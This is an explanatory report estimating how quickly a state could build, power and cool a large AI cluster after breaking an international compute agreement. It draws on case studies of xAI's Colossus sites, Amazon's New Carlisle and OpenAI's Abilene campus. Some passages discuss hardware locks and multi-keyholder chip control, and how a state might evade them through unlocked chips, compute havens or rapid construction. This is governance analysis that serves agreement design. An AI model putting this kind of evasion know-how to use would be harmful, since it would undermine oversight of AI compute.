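# How fast a state could build, power and cool a large AI cluster

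## What is being timed, and why it matters for control of AI compute

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest are among the most expensive construction projects in the world. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and use roughly one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as the city of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The report is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements.

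How long it takes to build a large AI cluster matters to investors and to anyone designing an international agreement on AI. Many proposed agreements would work by controlling the specialised chips, or compute, that AI development depends on. A government that had joined one might later want chips nobody else controlled. It would then have to house, power and cool them, so the agreement's value depends partly on how long that takes.

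### Governed and ungoverned compute

AI compute is governed if the holder of the chips needs other parties' consent to use them, and ungoverned otherwise. Nearly all AI chips in service today are ungoverned.

Control of AI compute can rely on inspectors or on the hardware itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on inspections. Its draft treaty would ban clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the control into the chip. Thousands of small circuits would allow essential operations only while they hold a recent licence. The licence would run down with use, and the chip would stop working unless the holder of a signing key issued another.

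Petrie suggests splitting the power to sign among several independent parties, so that stealing one key would not unlock everything. Multi-keyholder control uses such a split mainly to share control over the chips, which run only if a set number of independent keyholders authorize them. With five keyholders and a threshold of four, no government could run the chips alone, and any two could stop them.

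The idea is a few years old and is still only a proposal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of compute, called the proposal speculative, and warned that it could either spread power or concentrate it in every party with a veto. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the veto mainly as a way for states that lag in AI to pressure the leaders to slow down or share. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares joint control of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and found no prototype. Basic questions remain open, such as what happens when a keyholder fails to respond. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, which would count a chip's operations, would take 18 months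 to four years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take four more years. Any state that breaks out of such an arrangement will therefore probably do so some years from now, with the construction industry it has then.

A lock restricts only the chips that carry it, as Aarne and Petrie accept. They argue that no member could rewrite the jointly signed rules alone, but that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing unlocked ones, which "would give others a chance to react." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a country that stays outside and sets itself up as a "compute haven", and proposes that members withhold advanced chips from it. Both treat chips as the obstacle. The state would also need buildings, electricity and cooling, but these lengthen the delay only if they take longer than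 the chips do. A lock's value against a determined government also depends on how many ungoverned chips that government already holds, how soon others notice the change and whether they are willing to act.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time an actor needs to reach a given prohibited capability after deciding to break an arrangement. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, where it means the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon. For AI, it includes building the cluster and then running its chips for the weeks or months needed to train a large model.

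*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions and leaves open how long a state would need to build a covert AI data center (the breakout time). Barnett and Scher expect the answer to depend on how much data center capacity the state already has and on the controls on its chips. Secrecy would hardly speed up construction, so the time an open project takes is a reasonable minimum for a covert one. They want the number because deterrence depends on it. If states keep each other's AI programs in check by threatening sabotage, they must detect a dangerous project and respond before it is finished.

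Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar condition to model a pause in AI development between two powers. The model centers on the response window, the time a country has to act on a secret advance by the other. The window shrinks as computing capacity grows during the pause, because a secret advance would succeed sooner. In Gan's worked example, both sides gain from cooperating only while the window is at least 6.89 months, and it falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. The inputs are illustrative, and the model treats compute as growing smoothly, without representing the construction of data centers. Still, if the threshold is anywhere near seven months, a half-year difference in construction time could decide whether an agreement holds.

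Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses building times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and the fastest frontier data center so far took about four. Finke recommends four months' notice. That is the cautious choice, but the two figures are for sites of different sizes, and only the four-month build has actually been completed. Using the 12-month figure instead would triple the notice period.

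### The parts of an AI facility

Electricity reaches an AI chip through a chain of equipment that starts at the public grid, a power plant on the site, or both. Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a site generates for its own use without passing it through the grid. The Abilene site begins on its own gas turbines and adds a grid connection later.

High-voltage lines end at a substation, usually a yard beside the data center. Transformers there lower the voltage, and smaller ones near the buildings lower it again. Switchgear (circuit breakers and switches in metal cabinets) divides the supply among the halls and cuts off any faulty circuit. If the supply fails, batteries typically carry the load for the short time until diesel generators start. Operators often buy enough generators to cover the whole site, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly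 have far fewer, so a builder in a hurry may also be able to install fewer.

The chain ends at the racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the servers. One standard Nvidia rack contains 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack draws in an ordinary data center.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, too much for fans and air conditioning to remove. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and absorbs the heat. The coolant leaves the rack and warms a loop of water, which carries the heat out of the computer hall to a chiller. The chiller works like a refrigerator. An air-cooled chiller releases the heat by blowing outside air across its coils, while a water-cooled chiller transfers it to another loop of water, which loses heat by evaporation in a cooling tower.

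The shell is the finished building before the electrical gear, cooling, racks and network go in. Fit-out is the installation of that equipment.

### Units

IT power is the electricity that servers and networking draw. Facility power is IT power plus cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 30 percent more electricity than its IT equipment uses. PUE is highest on hot days, when cooling uses the most power. Google averaged 1.09 over 2025, but for peak demand Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. A "one-gigawatt" data center may have a gigawatt for its IT equipment or, if the figure covers the whole facility, only 700 to 830 megawatts (MW).

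In a cluster of 100,000 chips rated at 1 kilowatt each, the chips alone draw 100 MW. Epoch AI calculates that the other parts of Nvidia's GB200 servers raise the total by a factor of 1.53, to 153 MW. Switches and management machines add another 14 percent, which brings IT power to 174 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, facility power is 244 MW. At the same ratios, a gigawatt of facility power supports about 410,000 such chips.

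Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2 quadrillion operations per second. A chip with twice that peak counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading sites of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100e and projected 1.4 million for the most powerful site of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses the unit but cautions that a count of operations is only a partial measure; memory and the connections between chips also affect how well a cluster trains a model.

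The power needed per H100e also varies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A site with more efficient chips would need less electricity for the same capacity. Such estimates have a wide margin of error. When Epoch AI infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

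### A model of the schedule

Suppose a government wants one batch of chips running in one new facility. Installation can begin once the last necessary item has arrived:

finishing time = latest of (chips, building, power, cooling) + installation

In an invented example, the building is ready in month 7, the chips in month 8, cooling in month 10 and power in month 12. Installation starts once all four are ready and takes three months, so the project finishes in month 15. Completing the building in half the time would not change that date. Getting power six months earlier would save only two months, because cooling would then be the last to arrive. Project managers use the term "critical path" for the chain of dependent steps that sets the finishing date, and speeding up one step often just moves the critical path to another. This calculation is slightly pessimistic, since crews can do some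 of the installation while they wait for the last item.

Large sites open in stages, and for these a single finishing date is misleading. What matters is how much compute works at a given time:

usable chips at time *t* = smaller of (chips delivered by *t*, IT power available at *t* ÷ IT power per chip)

Power counts as available only where the building is finished and the cooling works. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical site where each chip needs 2 kilowatts of IT power.

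| Month | Chips delivered | IT power available | Chips that power can run | Usable chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50,000 | 40 MW | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 | 80,000 | 160 MW | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 18 | 110,000 | 400 MW | 200,000 | 110,000 |

In month 6, 30,000 chips are in storage because there isn't enough electricity to run them. By month 18, 180 MW of finished capacity is idle because there aren't enough chips. Building faster helps a state in the first situation, but only more chips would help in the second. Which situation applies to China or the United States is an empirical question (see "Whether chips or facilities arrive last").

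The staged formula also changes breakout time from the time needed to finish the site to the time needed to get enough chips running for the prohibited capability. If that capability needed 60,000 chips, and both deliveries and power grew steadily between the dates in the table, the site would reach that number in month 10, long before its last building opened.

### Where the clock starts

Time to power is the time from a stated starting point until chips run on site. The starting point can be the government's decision, project approval or the first clearing of the ground, and published figures differ partly because they use different ones. Epoch AI begins its construction timelines when land clearing or building work becomes visible or appears in permits. Its figures therefore omit much of the time spent earlier on choosing a site, designing the facility and ordering equipment with long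 delivery times.

At Horinger, the measured build time depends heavily on which start date and which building are used. Crews began clearing land there on October 8, 2023. The first building was structurally complete by February 24, 2025, and Epoch AI judged it operational on June 11. That building took 20 months counted from land clearing, but only three and a half counted from the finished structure. Another building, on ground that crews began clearing the same day, was not operational until May 2026, 31 months after the start.

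The end date of a project is no clearer than its start date. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the computing clusters come online. Where it lacks direct evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a site first operates 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling and power are still missing. Many published dates are therefore partly estimates. The best-known record, the 122 days in which xAI reportedly built its Colossus cluster, is hard to interpret without knowing what was already on the site when the count began.

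Breakout time should be measured from the government's decision to break the arrangement. A figure that starts at land clearing leaves out the time spent on preparations, so it is too short unless the government already had a site, a design and equipment on order when it decided.

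## How long the largest AI data centers have taken to build

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, holds the best-known speed records in AI construction. It built two large sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, in and around Memphis, Tennessee, without waiting for a permanent power supply or settled permits. The two largest rival sites took about twice as long as Colossus 2 to get their first chips running.

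### Colossus 1

Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, reports that xAI's teams built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days, but does not say when the 122 days began. Supermicro, which supplied servers for the cluster, sponsored the article, and Kennedy needed approval from Musk's team to show the site.

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work started on April 24, 2024, when a road appeared in satellite images of a former Electrolux factory. By August 11 about 25,000 H100s were running on 35 MW of IT power, and by September 2 there were 100,000 on 139 MW. That took 131 days, nine more than the advertised 122. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and their power supplies, also gives a build time of four months in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2*, but it counts from the delivery of the first mobile gas generators. The profile's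 timeline puts that delivery in June, which would make the build time three months.

It is harder to say how many of the chips had power in September 2024. Epoch AI's megawatt figures work out at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip on every date up to early 2025, which suggests that it calculated them from chip counts. If so, they are not independent evidence of how many chips the site could power. Kennedy's account is better evidence. Kennedy visited after the first phase was finished, when all four halls of 25,000 chips were running, and could not open a server because the machines were busy with training jobs. The 25,000 chips of August would fill one hall.

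The cluster doubled to 200,000 H100e by February 17, 2025, almost ten months after work began. xAI reported at the time that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. In July it added another 30,000 newer chips, bringing the site to an estimated 276,000 H100e and 340 MW. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, gave similar totals of over 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW.

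The 122 days do not include constructing the building, because xAI put the cluster in an existing factory, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says xAI built it "from scratch". The count also omits the time xAI spent finding the site, designing the conversion and ordering chips, and it ends long before the site had permanent power and cooling.

Utilities had told xAI that a grid connection would take years, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. In May 2025 the site was getting only 150 MW from the grid, while its 278 MW of IT equipment would have needed about 390 MW at peak, assuming a PUE of 1.4. Turbines had to cover most of the difference. Aerial photographs showed as many as 35 of them, although xAI's permit was for 15. The third substation was not connected until the winter of 2025–26. Around the same time xAI replaced its air-cooled chillers with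 cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW for some weeks during the change. By February 2026, nearly 22 months after the road appeared, the permanent equipment looked complete.

A government in a hurry could also install chips first and permanent equipment later. But Finke's four-month figure for the fastest frontier data center fits this build, which provided about 139 MW in an existing factory. That is roughly a seventh of the capacity of a gigawatt site.

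### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the better guide to how fast a gigawatt-scale data center can be built. The table lists the steps given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, with a later update from Epoch AI's database.

| Date | Months since site work began | IT power | Capacity (H100e) | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 28, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Land clearing starts beside an existing building |
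| Oct 19, 2025 | 7.7 | 239 MW | 278,000 | First turbines and batteries connected |
| Jan 13, 2026 | 10.5 | 239 MW | 278,000 | New cooling equipment nearly complete |
| Apr 6, 2026 | 13.3 | 490 MW | 556,000 | First new cooling array running |
| Jun 15, 2026 | 15.5 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | Third building half roofed |
| End of Nov 2026 | 21 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | Grid connection under way |

Here too xAI started with an existing building, a warehouse of a million square feet dating from 2023. It bought the warehouse and two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres on March 7, 2025, a week after the first visible work.

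Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the next stage as going "from zero to 200MW in six months". They had counted 119 chillers in an image from August 22, so the 200 MW is cooling capacity. Some racks had arrived in July. The cooling was ready before the power supply. On September 8, Epoch AI judged that the gas turbines were in place but not fully connected, and by October 19 they looked finished. Other observers reported seven turbines working in September, so the chips may have started running a few weeks before the October image.

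By January 2026 the site was no longer short of power. Its power plant had about 495 MW of turbines, while 239 MW of IT equipment would need about 335 MW at a PUE of 1.4. More chillers had arrived, but the first large fan array for the expansion was still unfinished, and Epoch AI kept its estimate of IT capacity at 239 MW. It raised the estimate to 490 MW in April, when the array was operating. Cooling was probably the limit that winter, although a late delivery of chips would have looked the same in satellite images.

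The June figure of 946 MW is based partly on SpaceX's share prospectus, which described a coming expansion of at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI checked whether the site could support it and found enough visible cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. Both are slightly below 946 MW but well within the error of such estimates. At a PUE of 1.4, facility power would have been about 1.3 GW. The site therefore passed 1 GW of facility power somewhere between April and mid-June, 13 to 15.5 months after work began.

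Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of IT power later in the year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 MW on November 6, behind Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW, the largest of any AI data center it knows of. Musk has announced two more buildings for the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

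### Power from across the state line

Colossus 2 opened without a grid connection, and the only gas line to the site was a small domestic one. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, filled it with turbines and ran power lines to the data center. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the choice of site to opposition in Memphis, where the chamber of commerce had said no turbines would go up in the city. Epoch AI suggests xAI may also have expected faster approval in Mississippi.

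In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. Cleanview counts 18 turbines that summer, 27 by the end of the year and, in mid-May 2026, about 59 with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. The regulator approved 41 permanent generators in March 2026, but xAI had installed none of them by May, and one of the largest AI data centers in the world was still running entirely on equipment that xAI called temporary. Batteries help to steady the supply. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container, in a July 2026 image of the Memphis site.

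The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. The plaintiffs allege that xAI installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). They want pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Other groups have appealed the permit for the permanent generators, and residents have sued separately over noise (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

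In May the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. By relying on the turbines, xAI had taken the risk that a single order could idle the whole site.

The Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to have the suit ended, but the court refused on October 19. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported five days later that the department had filed a claim seeking a declaration that it has the power to end the case. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request for dismissal. She accepted that the Mississippi regulator had told xAI the regulator's position, but held that the court was not bound by that position and that the plant is not a "mobile source" exempt from permits. The case is going ahead, but it has not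 visibly slowed construction. The site's estimated IT power has grown from 490 to 1,246 MW since the NAACP sued.

xAI may soon depend less on the turbines. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was connecting to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, and would get "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) points out that TVA had given no amount or date. The last approval it had documented was for something above 100 MW. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the link was live. Even if the full gigawatt is now available, it arrived 21 months after site work began and about 13 months after the first chips were running.

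### How Epoch AI dates a build

Few builders publish dates as detailed as these, so the wider record depends heavily on Epoch AI's reading of satellite images and permits. Epoch AI looks for three milestones: the first visible site work, the start of operation, and when facility power reaches 1 GW. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and show land clearing and new roofs. Sharper images, which show individual cooling units, are available only sporadically. Permits give the number of generators and the planned buildings, and company statements sometimes give the number of chips.

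Images and permits show little about the inside of a building, so Epoch AI assumes by default that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is finished. It also dates each milestone by the earliest evidence for it, so the site may have reached that milestone weeks earlier. When an image or permit first puts a campus above 1 GW, the campus may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

Estimates of size have a separate error. Real cooling capacity could in theory be half or double the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The conclusion about Colossus 2 would hold even if the error were fairly large. If the 946 MW estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, the site would still have had about 676 MW of IT power in June, or about 950 MW of facility power.

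### New Carlisle and Abilene

Two other American campuses have reached a similar size. Amazon built the one in New Carlisle for Anthropic on farmland and connected it to the grid. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, land clearing began on February 9, 2024, and the first seven buildings, with 398 MW of IT power, were operational by June 23, 2025. IT power reached 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October 2026. Because Amazon's buildings have no large cooling equipment outside, the dates are estimated from roofs and backup generators and are less certain than those for Colossus. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings and partly confirms the dates.

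OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene opened in smaller steps. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates land clearing to May 31, 2024, and full operation of the first building, at 103 MW, to September 26, 2025. The second building followed in December. Six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, were in use by September 2026, according to Oracle, which owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1 and took the campus to 824 MW, but it extrapolated that date from the pace of an earlier building. The site already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which its owner enlarged in 2024 and which could supply the first two buildings.

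| Site | First visible work | First recorded compute | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | 35 MW after 3.6 months | Not planned |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | 239 MW after 7.7 months | After 13 to 15.5 months |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | 398 MW after 16.5 months | After about 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | After about 29 months (estimated) |

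The compute column gives IT power, and the last column assumes Epoch AI's usual PUE for each company.

Published figures for the same campuses are often shorter. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months, less than half of Epoch AI's 16.5 months. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for the first phase at Abilene, counted from the start of vertical construction in September 2024. Other sources give 13 months, which would match the time from land clearing to the delivery of the first racks in June 2025.

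Capacity grew fairly quickly once the first chips were running. Colossus 2 added about 90 MW of IT power a month between October 2025 and June 2026. New Carlisle added 57 MW a month over its first nine months, and Abilene added about 55 MW a month over 13 months. The first stage at New Carlisle had an estimated 300,000 H100e, and Abilene's first building had 127,000, so a project that needs 100,000 H100e may be close to its goal on the day a large campus opens.

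Work at Abilene started fast but later fell behind schedule. Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings, and Texas approved the permit for an on-site power plant in six days. But in its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. The builder, Crusoe, had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings by March 2026. Cleanview says they were still not online in June, while Epoch AI says they were running from late May. Cleanview concludes that New Carlisle, which used ordinary grid power, was the first gigawatt data center, ahead of rivals that built their own power plants to save time.

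### What was forecast and what happened

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. All five forecast dates were too early, even though they were only two to eight months away and the sites were already well into construction.

New Carlisle was due in January 2026 and was ready by March. Colossus 2 was due in February, based on xAI's projection of a 12-month build, but wasn't ready until some time between April and June. Abilene was due in July, but after Oracle revealed in April that only 200 MW was working there, Epoch AI moved the expected date for the last two buildings back to November (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

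Neither of the other two sites had reached 1 GW by the end of November. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which was due to reach it in May, had 676 MW of IT power. Part of the gap is because Epoch AI has since learned that several buildings it had counted were not for AI. Microsoft's Fayetteville site, a borderline case, was due in March, but no Microsoft site had more than 636 MW of IT power in late November, which is less than 900 MW in total even at a PUE of 1.4.

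A delay of two to four months is small for a construction project of this size. It matters more for an agreement whose members might have about half a year to respond, and it helps them, because a breakout planned on the builder's own schedule would probably run late. It is also a reason for caution about larger forecasts. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction and expects to have about 13 GW in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. No single campus has yet reached 1.3 GW of IT power, though SpaceX would build at many sites at once.

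### National estimates

Most countries have too few large AI data centers to calculate an average build time. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, estimates how long a 100 MW facility would take in ten countries, from project approval to the first running chips (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is fastest, at about 22 months. The estimates are 24 months for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

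These numbers are informed judgments. For the American estimate, Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined 20 American projects in Epoch AI's database. Those that generated their own power took an average of 13 months to reach first operation, and those on the grid took 25. They raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections are growing and the database probably overrepresents fast projects. The published estimate of 24 months is the midpoint. The researchers have moderate to high confidence in it, but only moderate to low confidence in their figures for other countries. Their estimate for grid-powered projects in India, for instance, relies on two data centers by one company.

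The estimates leave out the time for land permits and early planning, which can be long and is seldom public. One company in the same study took six years from buying land in Mumbai to operating a 100 MW data center there. The figure for the Emirates also excludes the effects of the war with Iran, which the study covers in separate scenarios with delays of six months to a year. The estimates end at first operation, and the study assumes another 12 months before all 100 MW is running, which would bring the total in the United States to three years.

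The ten countries do not include China, the state most likely to matter for a compute agreement, but the estimates help show what causes delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the differences between countries mainly to regulation and grid connections. Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and in Britain outside Scotland a connection can take five years or more. A government that could waive permits and put its project first in the grid queue might therefore build much faster than its national average.

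Money alone would help less, because private builders already have strong reasons to hurry. In the study's financial model, a one-year delay costs an American 100 MW data center about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

### Which projects get counted

Almost all of this evidence comes from relatively successful projects. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has begun and completion looks likely, so the database omits projects that were abandoned while waiting for a permit or a grid connection. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

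Averages of finished projects also understate how long gigawatt campuses take, because most started in 2024 or later and only the quicker ones have had time to open. Stargate's second Texas site, planned for 1,400 MW, had no IT power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. In March 2026, a state agency blocked the gas pipeline route for another Stargate project, on New Mexico's border with Mexico. Cleanview thinks the project could be years late if opponents also slow the federal permits.

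According to SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, developers had said they would open nearly 600 data centers in 2026, totaling more than 30 GW. SynMax now expects about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open on schedule.

Build times vary widely, even among finished sites. Google's Omaha site took 28 months from the start of land clearing to its first operational building, which has 79 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Colossus 2 reached three times that capacity in under eight months.

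The famous cases are far too optimistic for a typical project. But an agreement's designers must plan for the quickest plausible breakout, and a determined government would choose its best site and put its best crews there. The Colossus builds are the right place for them to start, provided they account for what was available to xAI. It found a large empty building both times, and for Colossus 2 it also found a disused power plant nearby and a company with hundreds of megawatts of turbines to rent.

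## Finding a site: new ground, existing buildings and seized data centers

A builder can save time by choosing a site where some of the work is already done. An empty warehouse provides the building shell. A cryptocurrency mine usually has a large power connection too, and a working data center also has cooling and a network. The table gives one real case for each starting point, with capacities in IT power.

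| Starting point | What already exists | Case | Capacity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open land | Nothing | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW | 16.5 months |
| Warehouse or factory | Shell | xAI, Colossus 1 | 139 MW | 4.3 months |
| Site with a large power connection | Grid connection, often a shell | Galaxy, Helios | 133 MW | 15 to 18 months |
| Working data center | Shell, power, cooling, network | Meta, five data centers emptied for AI | About 180 MW | "A matter of months" |

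Sites that needed less work were not consistently faster to build. Helios had a building and a power supply from the start, yet it took about as long as New Carlisle, which began as farmland and opened with three times the capacity. How much of a hurry the builder was in and what it was willing to do without seem to matter at least as much as the starting point.

### Open land

On open land the builder has to do everything, from grading the ground to connecting the substation. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which started with an existing warehouse and took longer than projected. New Carlisle, which took about 25 months, is a better guide to the fastest pace on open land so far.

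Many developers still prefer to build on new ground, because they can design the floors, wiring and pipes for AI racks from the start. In Bisnow's *Retrofits Of Older Data Centers Are Not Part Of Developers' AI Playbook*, Malcolm Ferguson of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise says starting on "a fresh piece of land next door" is much easier than refitting an old hall.

### Warehouses and factories

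A warehouse provides a roof, walls and a large flat floor. It lacks outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, the three features Epoch AI uses to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Of these, the builder can skip only the generators, and still has to supply cooling and power. A factory has the further advantage that its floor can often carry heavy machinery.

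xAI has converted at least three such buildings. The most recent, after the two Colossus sites, is a former logistics warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, close to Colossus 2. xAI bought it in December 2025, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, and was refitting it by January 8, when the Mississippi governor's office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) announced the project. CNR's *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi* reports that the first phase began operating in February.

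xAI went from purchase to first operation in three months at most, but the size of the first phase is unclear and may have been small. The company also had a power plant nearby and crews who had just done the same work at Colossus 2, and a government starting its first conversion would have neither.

### Sites that already have power

Bitcoin mines are halls of computers that earn cryptocurrency by running calculations. Their machines are useless for AI, but the largest mines draw as much electricity as a big AI data center. In late 2023, Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian company Bitfarms, concluded that the company's power supplies were worth more than its mining (Tully, 2026, *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). The company is now called Keel Infrastructure and is moving into AI.

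The Helios campus in Afton, Texas, is an example of such a conversion. It opened in 2022 as a 180 MW bitcoin mine. Its current owner, Galaxy Digital, has turned the original building into an AI data center with 133 MW of IT power and leases it to the cloud company CoreWeave. *Reinventing Helios for the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure*, by the builder Clayco, gives a time of about 18 months from demolition of the mining equipment to commissioning. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* gives 15 months, from land clearing in May 2025 to full operation at the end of August 2026. Epoch AI estimated the end date by adding two months to the planned completion at the end of June, to allow for remaining construction and chip installation.

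Galaxy kept the shell and the power connection and replaced nearly everything else. Crews raised the 1,050-foot-long structure by more than two feet to make room for new equipment, strengthened the slab and foundations, and installed more than 90 chillers. The work needed about 1,350 people at its peak, many of them in temporary housing, and required a concrete plant on the site. The conversion took longer than building the mine, which took only ten months according to DatacenterDynamics' *CoreWeave leases another 260MW capacity from Galaxy in Texas*.

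A builder in more of a hurry could probably beat 18 months. CoreWeave's lease set the end of June 2026 as the date for the full 133 MW, and Galaxy says it delivered on schedule. Galaxy was working to that date, while xAI was racing its competitors.

Galaxy is now putting up new buildings on open land beside the old one. Foundations for the first were visible in June 2026. Galaxy expects to start handing over halls in the first half of 2027, and Epoch AI assumes that two new buildings with 264 MW will be running by the end of that year. If so, new construction will provide twice the capacity of the conversion in about the same time. The old building was useful, but the campus's approval for 1.63 GW of electricity was more valuable.

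Aluminum smelters and closed power plants should offer the same advantage, because both have high-capacity grid connections. Their buildings are less likely to suit servers, so a builder would probably put new halls next to the substation. xAI instead used the old plant in Southaven as a site for turbines.

### Prefabricated parts and tents

Builders can also shorten construction by making more of the facility in factories. More than 120 electrical rooms arrived at Helios already tested, with their transformers, switchboards and backup batteries inside. So did 95 chiller units mounted on frames. Suppliers made them while crews were still working on the foundations, and Clayco estimates that this saved six months compared with assembling everything on site. The saving depends on ordering early, so a government that had not settled its design before it broke an agreement would save less time.

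Meta has gone further at its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, where much of the new space is in large weatherproof tents that it calls rapid deployment structures. Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* reports that five of them, each about 125,000 square feet, took three months to build. Five earlier buildings on the campus had taken two to three years. The three months are counted from April 2026, the construction start date in city permits. But *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) had already shown tents going up there in July 2025, so either the figure covers only a later group of tents or the April date is wrong.

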